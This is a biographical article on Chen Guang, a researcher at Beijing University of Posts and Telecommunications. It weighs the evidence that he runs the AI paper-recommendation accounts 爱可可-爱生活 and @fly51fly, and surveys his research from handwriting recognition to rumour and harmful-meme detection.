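# Chen Guang, the BUPT lecturer behind 爱可可-爱生活 and @fly51fly

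## Who Chen Guang is and how the accounts are tied to BUPT

Chen Guang (陈光) is a Chinese academic at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT) who works on web search, text and images. Chen is also known outside the university for two social-media accounts that recommend new papers on artificial intelligence every day, 爱可可-爱生活 (Ai Keke-Ai Shenghuo, roughly "love Keke, love life") on the Chinese microblogging service Weibo and @fly51fly on X, formerly Twitter. On both, Chen mostly selects and summarises other people's work.

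Chen's university career and the accounts' connection with BUPT are both documented. The evidence linking the accounts to Chen by name is much weaker.

### BUPT and the PRIS laboratory

BUPT, or 北邮 (Beiyou) for short, is a public university in the Haidian district of Beijing that specialises in communications engineering and related computing. One of its research units is the Pattern Recognition and Intelligent System Laboratory (PRIS). Pattern recognition is an older label for problems that people now mostly class as machine learning, such as recognising handwritten characters or the words in a recording.

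The fullest account of the laboratory's staff is *北邮信息与通信工程学院导师组介绍(十四)*, part 14 of an introduction to the supervisors at BUPT's School of Information and Communication Engineering. It appears undated on a website for people preparing for China's postgraduate entrance examination. Each entry is a short biography, usually in Chinese followed by rougher English. The entries differ enough in style and detail that the staff probably wrote their own, so they are best treated as self-descriptions republished by a third party.

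*北邮信息与通信工程学院导师组介绍(十四)* lists Guo Jun as dean of the school and director of the laboratory, with two BUPT degrees from the 1980s and a 1993 doctorate from Tohoku Gakuin University in Japan. He worked on search across different media, filtering text messages, analysing public opinion online, and network management. In the same supervisor group, Zhang Honggang, who ran the school's teaching and research centre for web search, worked on finding and filtering images and on automatically analysing surveillance video. Liu Gang worked on speech recognition and audio search, and Zhang Bin on locating faults in telecommunications networks. Much of this was applied work funded by the state through the National Natural Science Foundation and the 863 programme, a national scheme for high technology.

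Xu Weiran handled much of the work on text. His entry in *北邮信息与通信工程学院导师组介绍(十四)* describes him as an associate professor in information retrieval who took part in international evaluations, including TREC (the Text REtrieval Conference), a yearly exercise in which teams run their search systems on the same tasks and compare results. Xu now leads a language group inside PRIS. According to Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications' *Professor Weiran Xu Natural Language Processing Research Group*, its members study large language models: how to train bigger ones on limited hardware, improve their reasoning and coding, correct facts inside them, and align them with human preferences. Xu is the only supervisor on the group's page. Chen does not appear there, but this isn't evidence against his membership of PRIS, because the page covers only one group in the laboratory.

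### From the accounts to the laboratory

The most useful source on the accounts' side is a profile on the code-sharing site GitHub under the user name fly51fly, the same as the handle on X. The owner's description begins "BUPT prof" and offers to share the latest AI papers. The owner lists PRIS as an affiliation and Beijing as a location, and links to weibo.com/fly51fly, the address of the 爱可可-爱生活 account. A GitHub user listing also shows 爱可可-爱生活 as the display name beside the handle fly51fly.

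The display name and the link both lead to the Weibo account. Next to "BUPT" and "Beijing", "PRIS" almost certainly refers to Guo Jun's laboratory. The tie to X is a little weaker. The profile has no link to X, so the connection rests on an unusual handle and the same habit of recommending papers. Someone else could have registered the handle there, though it would be odd for a stranger to take the name and then keep up the same daily work.

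The GitHub profile is self-reported, and GitHub does not check users' affiliations with their universities. Anyone can also link to a Weibo account they do not own, so a link back from Weibo to the GitHub profile would be better evidence that one person controls both. The profile does name the laboratory where he claims to have a post, which makes the claim more credible because people who work there could easily expose it if it were false.

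The profile also doesn't include the name Chen Guang or any other personal name. On its own, it only narrows the owner down to the teaching staff of one laboratory. The supervisor list explicitly places six people there: Guo Jun, Liu Gang, Xu Weiran, Zhang Bin, Zhang Chuang and Chen Guang. Others in the same supervisor group worked closely with them, and the laboratory may have hired more staff since. Chen's entry doesn't mention Weibo, GitHub or any public writing about AI.

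The evidence about Chen and the evidence about the accounts both lead to PRIS, but no page has turned up in which Chen, BUPT or an interviewer gives the name and the account together. The most natural places to find one are the Weibo and X profiles or the programme of a public talk. Until one is found, the attribution to Chen is plausible and fits everything on the GitHub profile, but the profile doesn't prove it. Chen's research interests add little evidence, because anybody in the laboratory would be expected to have an interest in AI papers.

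### Chen's post, degrees and teaching

Chen's entry in the supervisor list gives a bachelor's degree from BUPT in 2000 and a doctorate in signal and information processing, also from BUPT, in 2006, after which Chen joined PRIS. It doesn't give the subject of the first degree or list a master's degree. Chen may not have taken one, since some Chinese students go straight from a bachelor's degree into doctoral study. Studying only at BUPT, as Chen appears to have done, was common but not universal among the colleagues on the list. Xu came to BUPT from Dalian University of Technology, and Zhang Honggang from Shandong University.

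The Chinese text lists Chen's main fields as pattern recognition, digital image and video processing, and web search. When the entry was written, Chen was working on projects to search and filter the whole web and to analyse 网络舆情, "online public sentiment". Systems for this analysis collect news and posts in bulk to track what people are discussing and how they feel about it, and government bodies are among their main customers in China. Chen had also been a principal researcher on work for the National Natural Science Foundation, had taken part in several other national projects, and had published one textbook, which the entry doesn't name.

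The English version is shorter and misleading in two places. Chen's degree appears as a "professional doctorate", which in English normally means a practice-based degree. The Chinese word 专业 here simply means a field of study, and the degree is an ordinary research doctorate. The English version also lists "graph and video processing" where the Chinese refers to images, so someone reading only the English might think Chen researches mathematical graphs, which are networks of points and links.

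Chen's rank in the list is 副教授 (associate professor), which at Chinese universities is above 讲师 (lecturer) and below 教授 (full professor). Calling Chen a lecturer is therefore fair in the everyday sense of someone who teaches at a university, but as a formal rank it is one step too low. Students and the public mostly use 老师 ("teacher"), a polite title for anyone who teaches at any level, so a reference to 陈老师 ("Teacher Chen") doesn't show Chen's rank.

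"BUPT prof" on the GitHub profile is compatible with this, because English speakers often use "professor" for associate professors too. For example, the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications page for Xu's group, in the same laboratory, has "Professor Weiran Xu" in its title and "Associate Professor" under his name. If the profile is Chen's, the word "prof" is not evidence for or against a promotion to full professor.

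The bigger uncertainty is when Chen held this rank, because the list has no date. Zhang Honggang's entry in *北邮信息与通信工程学院导师组介绍(十四)* mentions a year at Carnegie Mellon University that ended in July 2008, so the text dates from then or later, possibly much later. At least one entry is now out of date. It lists Xu as a supervisor of master's students only, but his group's page says he also supervises doctoral students. Chen's position may have changed too, so the list shows only that he was an associate professor at BUPT at some point after mid-2008.

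The list also describes Chen as a 硕士生导师, a supervisor of master's students. In China this qualification is separate from academic rank, and supervising doctoral students requires a further one. Liu Gang, for example, was listed as an associate professor who could recruit doctoral students, while Chen's entry does not mention that qualification.

There is almost no record of Chen's teaching, and Chen's entry lists no courses or students. Co-authorship doesn't establish whom Chen supervised, though junior co-authors in a university laboratory are often the supervisor's students. For example, Yuanmeng Yan wrote a 2021 paper with Chen and Hongzhan Lin. But a Yuanmeng Yan also appears among the graduates of Xu's group, working on the same kind of problem, so Yan's supervisor may have been someone other than Chen.

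### Other people called Chen Guang

Chen is one of the most common surnames in China, and 光 (guang, "light") is an ordinary character for a given name. The Latin spelling is even more ambiguous because it drops the tones and merges different characters, so 陈光 and 陈广 both become Chen Guang, or Guang Chen in Western order. A search for either spelling brings up unrelated academics.

dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, deals with this by adding a number to each person who shares a name. The BUPT researcher is dblp's *Guang Chen 0003*. Number 0001 is at Tongji University in Shanghai, in its school of computer science, and is probably the easiest to confuse with Chen. Number 0002 is at an institute of physics and chemistry in Xinjiang, and 0004 at a communications institute in Xi'an. The numbers only keep people apart and carry no ranking. There is also a disambiguation page for the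 bare name, which is a reason for caution with any paper signed "Guang Chen" that gives no affiliation. A page that does not name BUPT is no basis for a statement about this Chen.

The affiliation and the co-authors together are enough, for practical purposes, to match number 0003 with the 陈光 of the supervisor list. The affiliation alone would not quite be enough, since a large university can employ two people with the same name. Guo Jun is a co-author of 23 of the 24 works that dblp lists under number 0003 up to 2014. Xu Weiran, Zhang Honggang and Lin Zhiqing, who are in the same supervisor group as Chen, are also co-authors, and many of the titles contain the laboratory's initials. The earliest paper, from 2005, is by Chen, Zhang and Guo, so Chen was already publishing with members of the group a year before the doctorate. This is about as firm as an identification across two languages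 gets, and considerably firmer than the link between Chen and the accounts.

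## Published research, from handwriting recognition to harmful memes

Chen's published research began in 2005 with handwritten Chinese characters, then moved to web search and, in the 2020s, to rumours and harmful memes on social media. The main source is dblp's list for the BUPT Guang Chen, which in its 25 May 2025 version has 46 works from 2005 to 2024, not counting preprints of papers that also appeared at a conference.

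Shared co-authors tie the papers up to 2014 to Chen, but they help less with the later ones, because Guo Jun is on only five papers after 2014 and none after 2020. A BUPT e-mail address links the later papers to the earlier ones. It appears as Chen's address on a 2009 paper about a handwriting database, which lists PRIS as Chen's laboratory, and again on the 2021 paper about rumours and the 2024 paper about memes. A university would not normally give one address to two people, so the person who worked on handwriting with Guo is almost certainly the one who worked on memes fifteen years later. The address ties the papers only to one another, not to the Weibo and X accounts.

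### Gaps in the record

The BUPT list is missing at least one paper that may be his. *PRIS at TREC 2013 Microblog Track* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2013) has a Guang Chen as last author and the laboratory's initials in its title. The *Guang Chen* page on csauthors.net credits the same researcher as the BUPT list with at least 45 papers and adds an ORCID number, an identifier that researchers register for themselves. Like the BUPT list, the page lacks the 2013 paper and has nothing for 2015 or 2016. It probably draws on the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

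dblp's disambiguation page, *Guang Chen*, includes the 2024 paper "WPN: An Unlearning Method Based on N-pair Contrastive Learning in Language Models" among its unassigned papers. Unlearning means making a trained model stop producing certain content without retraining it from scratch. The topic would suit Chen, and Guang Chen is the last author, but none of the other three authors appears in the BUPT record. Without an affiliation, there is no good reason to credit the paper to this Chen. "SPCSE", a 2024 paper on representing the meaning of sentences, is a likelier candidate because one of its authors is a Zixin Chen, and a Zixin Chen also wrote a paper with the BUPT researcher that year. Both names are common, though, so the match is weak evidence.

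The same page lists dozens of papers from 2025, on subjects as different as self-driving cars, video editing, radio antennas and mathematics teaching, but doesn't show whether Chen wrote any of them. The BUPT list has no papers from 2025, but that isn't a sign that Chen stopped publishing, because a list from May would miss most of that year's papers.

### Handwritten characters

The 2005 paper, "Feature Extraction for Handwritten Chinese Character by Weighted Dynamic Mesh Based on Nonlinear Normalization", is the only one in the record with Chen as first author. It is about how to turn the picture of a character into numbers that a program can compare. Nonlinear normalisation stretches the crowded parts of a character and squeezes the empty ones, so the strokes fill the picture more evenly. A mesh divides the picture into cells, and the program takes measurements from each cell.

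The 2009 paper *HCL2000*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, introduced a database for testing handwriting recognition programs. Chen was the third of four authors. Researchers had mostly tested their systems on private collections, so nobody could compare the results directly. HCL2000 has 3,755 common simplified characters, each written by 1,000 people, making 3,755,000 small black-and-white images. The team collected them in 2000 with money from the state's 863 programme.

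The database also records each writer's age, sex, education and occupation, so Zhang and colleagues could test whose handwriting is hardest to read. They trained a program on 300 writers and tested it on the other 700. It misread 4.6% of characters by teachers, 7.1% of those by students and 24.7% of those by doctors. The figure for doctors is uncertain because they made up only 2.1% of the writers, or about 21 people. The program also did worse on the most educated writers than on those from technical colleges, which the team attributed to the most educated group not taking the task seriously.

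The paper also gives baseline results for other researchers to beat. A first step narrowed each image down to a group of at most 50 similar characters, and one of three statistical methods then chose among them. 未 and 末, for example, differ only in which horizontal stroke is longer. Methods that used information about which samples lay close together did better than linear discriminant analysis, an older method that draws straight boundaries between classes.

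The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences soon released larger databases, with handwriting from 1,020 writers. *Online and offline handwritten Chinese character recognition* gives benchmark results on them, including on a set that, like HCL2000, covers 3,755 characters. Besides scanned images, the databases include recordings of the pen's movement and whole passages of handwriting, neither of which HCL2000 had.

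### Searching tweets at TREC

By 2009 most of Chen's papers were about search. Twelve of the 24 works up to 2014 describe PRIS entries in TREC. The team searched blogs, medical records and legal documents, looked for people and organisations related to a given one, and recommended places to visit. Three more papers come from the Text Analysis Conference, a sister event where systems extract facts from documents.

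The 2011 Microblog Track is a good example of the work. *ICTNET at Microblog Track TREC 2011*, another team's paper (Cao, Gao and colleagues, 2011), describes the task as searching messy tweets for those about a given topic. Each of the 50 topics had a short query and the exact time at which an imagined user typed it. Systems could not return tweets posted after that time, because a real user could not have seen them.

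Tweets are hard to search because they are short. Someone looking for news about a flood may miss a useful tweet that mentions only a burst river. A common remedy is query expansion, which adds related words to the query before the search starts. In *PRIS at TREC2011 Micro-blog Track*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2011) chose the extra words using two methods, Electric Resistance Network and word activation force. The second is a measure that came from PRIS. They also compared their results with the best and median entries. Chen was eighth of nine authors, between Xu Weiran and Guo Jun.

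### Word activation forces

People who read "post" think of "office" more easily than "banana", an effect psychologists call activation. In *Word Activation Forces* (2012), Guo Jun, Chen and Xu Weiran tried to predict its strength from text alone by treating it like gravity. In Newton's law, the pull between two bodies grows with their masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. Here the "masses" come from how often two words occur together, and the distance is how far apart they usually are.

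Suppose the first word occurs A times in a collection of texts and the second occurs B times. The first comes shortly before the second C times, at an average distance of D words. The force of the first word on the second is then:

**force = (C / A) × (C / B) / D²**

In an invented example, "post" occurs 200 times, "office" occurs 100 times, and "post" comes shortly before "office" 40 times, always at a distance of one word. The force is (40/200) × (40/100) / 1², or 0.08. If "the" occurs 10,000 times and comes shortly before "office" 60 times, at an average distance of two words, the force is (60/10,000) × (60/100) / 2², or 0.0009. Although "the" comes before "office" more often than "post" does, its force is about 90 times weaker, because "the" comes before almost everything. Word order matters too, so "office" exerts a different force on "post".

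Synonyms need another step, since people seldom write "doctor" and "physician" side by side. The method compares each word's whole pattern of forces. If the same words pull on "doctor" and "physician", and those two pull on the same words, they count as close associates. *Word Activation Forces* reports that, in a test on more than 10,000 common English words, the method found synonyms, near-synonyms and antonyms about as accurately as people do. Including antonyms is a weakness if the aim is to find words with the same meaning. "Hot" and "cold" appear near many of the same words, so the method groups them together.

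The idea seems to have been mainly Guo's. *An Activation Force-based Affinity Measure for Analyzing Complex Networks* (Guo, Guo and Wang, 2011), written without Chen, had already used activation forces to weight the links in a network, and Guo was both first and corresponding author of the 2012 paper. The measure also had little time to spread, because word embeddings soon became the standard way to compare meanings. In this method, a program learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. In 2014 Chen, Guo and Xu themselves co-authored a paper on word similarity that used embeddings.

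### Neural networks from 2017

The bibliography lists no papers from 2015 or 2016. It also lacks the TREC paper, so some papers from those years may be missing too. The papers from 2017 onward mostly use neural networks and cover many more subjects than the earlier ones, including choosing the right answer to a question, extracting relations between people and things from text, correcting Chinese grammar, recommending products from reviews, and describing what happens in a video.

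Chen's work is more concentrated from 2021, largely because of one co-author, Lin Hongzhan, who is on ten of the eleven works from 2021 to 2024. Ma Jing of Hong Kong Baptist University also co-wrote six of those ten, all about rumours, fact-checking, sarcasm or memes.

### Rumours on Twitter

In *Rumor Detection on Twitter with Claim-Guided Hierarchical Graph Attention Networks* (2021), Lin, Ma and colleagues tried to tell from the replies to a tweet whether its claim was a rumour and, in some tests, whether the rumour was true. Replies are useful because people often challenge a false claim or post evidence against it, but many users agree with the claim or change the subject.

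Earlier systems mostly treated a conversation as a tree, with information flowing up or down between posts and their replies. Two replies to the same tweet had no direct link, even if one contradicted the other. Lin and colleagues connected each post to the post it answered and to the other replies to that post, and let information flow in every direction.

Their network, ClaHi-GAT, turns each post into a list of numbers and then updates it twice, each time mixing in the numbers of the posts connected to it. It learns how much weight to give each of them. Before setting the weights, it also blends in the original claim:

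**blended post = g × post + (1 − g) × claim**

Here g is a list of values between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each post. A reply such as "yeah, right" means little alone, so the network can take more of its content from the claim. Finally, the network compares every post with the claim, gives most weight to the posts that help confirm or contradict it, and predicts a label.

The team tested ClaHi-GAT on three public collections of Twitter conversations. Twitter15 and Twitter16 have four labels (non-rumour, true rumour, false rumour and unverified rumour), based on the verdicts of debunking websites such as Snopes. PHEME covers five breaking news stories and has two labels, rumour and non-rumour. The researchers compared the network with nine earlier systems using five-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the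 other four.

ClaHi-GAT correctly classified 84.7% of the Twitter15 and Twitter16 conversations with few layers of replies, compared with 79.0% for Bi-GCN, the best earlier system. The figures were 83.5% and 80.3% for conversations with more layers, and 85.9% and 83.5% on PHEME. A rumour detector is most useful before the rumour has spread widely, and ClaHi-GAT came close to its best accuracy after about 30 replies on Twitter15 and Twitter16, or about four hours on PHEME.

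The links between replies to the same post account for much of the gain. When the team removed them, accuracy fell by 5.6 points on Twitter15 and 4.3 on Twitter16, but only 1.1 on PHEME. Adding them to the old one-way tree raised accuracy by less than a point on any collection, so they help mainly when information can flow both ways.

These were good results for 2021. But the training and test conversations came from the same collections, and a new rumour may be about a subject that was not in the training data. Lin, Ma, Chen and three others addressed this problem in a 2022 paper on detecting rumours in subject areas with few labelled examples.

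### Harmful memes

By 2024 the group had largely stopped training its own networks for this kind of work and was building on large general models. In *Towards Low-Resource Harmful Meme Detection with LMM Agents*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) aimed to recognise harmful memes from only 50 labelled examples. New memes appear with every news event, too quickly for anyone to label thousands of them first. A meme's words and picture may also be harmless separately but harmful together.

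The method, LoReHM, uses the 50 examples in two ways without changing the model. For each new meme, a program finds the five examples most similar in picture and text and takes a majority vote of their labels. Separately, the model classifies all 50 examples without help, then reviews the ones it got wrong and builds a list of general lessons, adding, editing, upvoting or downvoting a lesson after each mistake. For the final decision, the model gets the new meme, the vote result and the list of lessons.

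Huang and colleagues tested this on memes about COVID-19 (HarM), Facebook's collection of hateful memes (FHM) and memes that demean women (MAMI). They used the openly available model LLaVA-34B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The scores below are macro-F1, out of 100. This measure penalises both missed harmful memes and false alarms, and gives the harmful and harmless classes equal weight.

| System | HarM | FHM | MAMI |
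|---|---|---|---|
| Mod-HATE, an earlier method for small samples | 69.6 | 53.9 | 68.8 |
| LLaVA-34B with 50 examples in the prompt | 62.6 | 63.7 | 74.5 |
| LLaVA-34B with LoReHM | 70.9 | 65.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o with no examples | 63.3 | 63.2 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o with 50 examples in the prompt | 70.2 | 65.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o with LoReHM | 73.0 | 70.1 | 83.0 |

LoReHM beat ordinary use of the same 50 examples in every case, and it doesn't have to show the model all of them each time. GPT-4o gained a modest 2.5 to 4.4 points. On MAMI, GPT-4o with no examples was already far ahead of Mod-HATE, so most of LoReHM's result there comes from the model.

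The vote could also lower scores. With the vote but not the lessons, LLaVA-34B scored 60.0 on FHM, lower than with no examples. The team suspected that LLaVA tended to follow the vote where GPT-4o would reassess it. Adding more labelled examples didn't reliably raise scores either, and in some set-ups it lowered them.

Several generations of stronger models have followed GPT-4o, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. LoReHM should work with newer models, as the team pointed out, but its advantage could shrink as models get better at judging memes on their own.

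Chen also co-authored two related projects in 2024. CofiPara is a method for identifying the target of a sarcastic post with a picture. MFC-Bench tests how well models that handle both pictures and text can check facts.

### Author order and supervision

In computer science, a paper's first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it. Chen's place in the author lists has changed much as one would expect over an academic career. Guo Jun is last on 20 of the 24 works up to 2014, and Chen is directly before him on 19 of those. From 2021, Chen is last on eight of the eleven works. Chen is also a corresponding author, the person who answers questions about a paper, on both the rumour study and the meme study.

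This makes it likely that Chen was supervising students by then, but it doesn't show who they were or what Chen contributed. Ma was also a corresponding author on both studies. Lin Hongzhan listed both BUPT and Hong Kong Baptist University as affiliations in 2021 but only the latter in 2024, so Ma could have been Lin's main supervisor for some or all of that time.

The expertise in rumours probably came from Ma as well. Four of the nine systems that ClaHi-GAT was tested against were Ma's earlier work, and Chen's record has no paper on rumours from before the two worked together. Lin and Ma had also published on harmful memes without Chen before the 2024 study, on which Lin was the project leader.

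Liangliang Chen is a better candidate for one of Chen Guang's own students, having been at BUPT in 2021 and written a 2023 paper on recommendation systems with Chen Guang as the only co-author. The second author of a two-author paper is quite likely to be the supervisor, but confirming that would require a thesis or a university record.

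## How the daily paper recommendations began and how they work

No interview or talk has turned up in which Chen explains the recommendations, so the motive for them is unclear. It is also unclear when either account opened or turned to machine learning. The display name 爱可可-爱生活 has nothing to do with computing, so the Weibo account may have started as a personal one and changed subject later, but that is a guess.

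The earliest dated trace is from April 2017, and it concerns a lecture course, not a paper.

### Hinton's lectures on Bilibili

On 15 April 2017 someone posted *【深度学习】神经网络机器学习课程(Geoffrey Hinton 2012)(英文字幕)* to the Chinese video site Bilibili. The video is a copy of a 2012 course on neural networks by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who did most to develop them. Its description links to a YouTube playlist, then gives "Sina Weibo @爱可可-爱生活" and the account's address.

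It isn't clear who uploaded the course. The uploader may well have been the Weibo account's owner, since people often sign their own videos with a social-media address and the description has no wording such as "reposted from". But a follower who found the lectures through Weibo could have added the address as a credit. Bilibili also lets uploaders edit their descriptions, so the address could have been added after the video was uploaded. Still, the Weibo account most likely had some connection with sharing machine-learning courses by 2017.

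The course has 78 short videos totalling just under 13 hours. Hinton starts with what machine learning is for and the perceptron, a very simple early network. He then explains backpropagation, which works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error so that training can adjust it. Later lectures cover networks for recognising objects in pictures and for handling sequences such as sentences. One is about learning to predict the next word, which developers now train large language models to do.

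YouTube is blocked in mainland China, so a copy on Bilibili made the lectures much easier to watch there, but the subtitles were in English, so the language barrier remained. The page showed about 12,000 plays. That count probably dates from early 2021, because the page also advertised Bilibili's 2021 New Year show. Going by the usual order of Bilibili's counters, 1,483 people had saved the course to their favourites. That is a respectable audience for a long technical course in English, but it doesn't show how many people followed the Weibo account, and no dated figure for that has been found.

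Sharing lectures was a sensible way to spread new research, because some of it wasn't in papers. The best-known example is RMSprop, which Hinton explains in a video of under 12 minutes. The method sets how far to adjust each connection during training, using smaller steps if recent corrections to that connection have been large and larger steps if they have been small. Hinton never published it as a paper, so researchers who used it cited the lecture.

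Parts of the course were also close to Chen's own work. Hinton spends 16 minutes on recognising handwritten digits, a similar but simpler problem than the one Chen had worked on with Chinese characters. Three more videos, about 27 minutes in all, cover searching for documents and images with autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress their input into a short code and then rebuild the input from it. The code has to keep the most important information, so similar documents tend to get similar codes, and a search program can compare the codes instead of the full texts. In semantic hashing, the code serves as an address in the computer's memory, and the program finds related documents by looking at nearby addresses.

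The timing is only weak evidence that Chen uploaded Hinton's course. Chen began publishing mostly on neural networks in the same year, 2017, and someone making that change might naturally study the course and share it, but many other people in China were learning about neural networks then.

### What the account owner offers readers

The owner of the fly51fly profile on GitHub describes the work as "Sharing latest AI papers & insights" and doesn't mention courses. The owner may have moved from courses to papers after 2017, or may have shared both all along and named only the main activity. The profile has no date, so we can't tell from it which is true.

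The GitHub profile description ends with the hashtags MachineLearning, AI and Innovation. Hashtags link to related posts on X but do nothing in a GitHub profile, so the owner probably wrote the text for X or a similar site and copied it to GitHub. The text is also entirely in English, which suits X better than Weibo.

X is blocked in mainland China and can be reached there only with special software, while most researchers elsewhere don't use Weibo. Posting the same paper on both would therefore be worthwhile even if the posts differed only in language. How much they differ isn't established.

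The word "Insights" suggests that the owner adds some explanation or comment to the titles and links. It is unclear how many papers the owner posts each day, how the owner finds them, or whether AI helps write the summaries. The use of AI would matter to readers because a language model can produce a fluent summary that overstates a result or leaves out an important condition. A person in a hurry can make the same mistakes, and the remedy in either case is to check the paper itself.

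### What a recommendation can do for a paper

No study or news report on the usefulness of Chen's accounts has turned up, nor has any published criticism of their selection or summaries. The paper *Position* (2024) looks at two similar accounts that share AI research on X, those of AK (@_akhaliq) and Aran Komatsuzaki (@arankomatsuzaki). AI researchers usually put their papers online as preprints, often months before a conference or journal publishes them. There are far too many for anyone to read, and accounts like these help people choose.

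One of the two accounts had shared 9,171 different papers and the other 1,273, though they do much the same job. The second was more selective, so a reader can learn more from its recommendations about what the person running it thought worth sharing. Without a similar count for @fly51fly, it is hard to know how selective its recommendations are.

Researchers disagree about whether sharing a paper brings it more citations. *Position* cites studies from 2016 and 2021 that found a link between a paper's presence on Twitter and its citations. But people tend to share papers that already look important, and those papers might have been cited just as often without the tweets. Trials can avoid this problem by choosing at random which papers to tweet. Two such trials, by Tonia and colleagues in 2016 and Branch and colleagues in 2023, found no significant effect on citations.

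The researchers compared papers shared by the two accounts on X with similar papers that weren't shared, and could include about three-quarters of the papers from each account. Matching papers this way is better than simply comparing shared and unshared ones, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the trials, because a curator may notice something promising in a paper that isn't in the data used for matching. However, a tweet from an account that researchers check every day could have more influence than an ordinary one, so the trial results may not apply to Chen's accounts. It is plausible but unproven that his accounts affect citations.

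Curators also affect whose work gets noticed. *Position* examined which authors each account shared most often, along with their geography and gender. If a curator keeps sharing work from the same well-known groups, readers may miss good papers from elsewhere. A curator in Beijing might choose a different mix from one in the United States, but only a count of the posts could show whether Chen does.

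### Chen's views on AI

The clearest public statement about AI from the owner of the accounts is the invitation on GitHub to "Join me in embracing the AI revolution!" The writer presumably thinks that AI will change a great deal and that people should take part. But this is a slogan in a one-line profile, and someone who worried about some uses of AI or expected slow progress could also write it. No statement by Chen on the safety or risks of AI has turned up, so there is not enough to say what Chen thinks about them.

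The recommendations are a poor substitute for such a statement. Someone who shares new papers every day will eventually share two that contradict each other, and can't agree with both. A paper may be worth reading because its method is clever, because people are arguing about it, or because it is wrong in an interesting way. Many are preprints that no reviewer has checked, and the curator has had little time to check them either. Summaries also normally repeat a paper's claims, so a confident sentence in a post may come from the paper rather than the curator.

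Hinton's course, for example, has more than three and a half hours on Hopfield nets, Boltzmann machines and belief nets, older kinds of network that most researchers no longer used by 2017. Whoever posted the lectures that year could have thought the course was still worth watching without thinking these were the best methods available. A post would be evidence of Chen's own opinion if Chen added a first-person judgement or defended the paper when readers questioned it.
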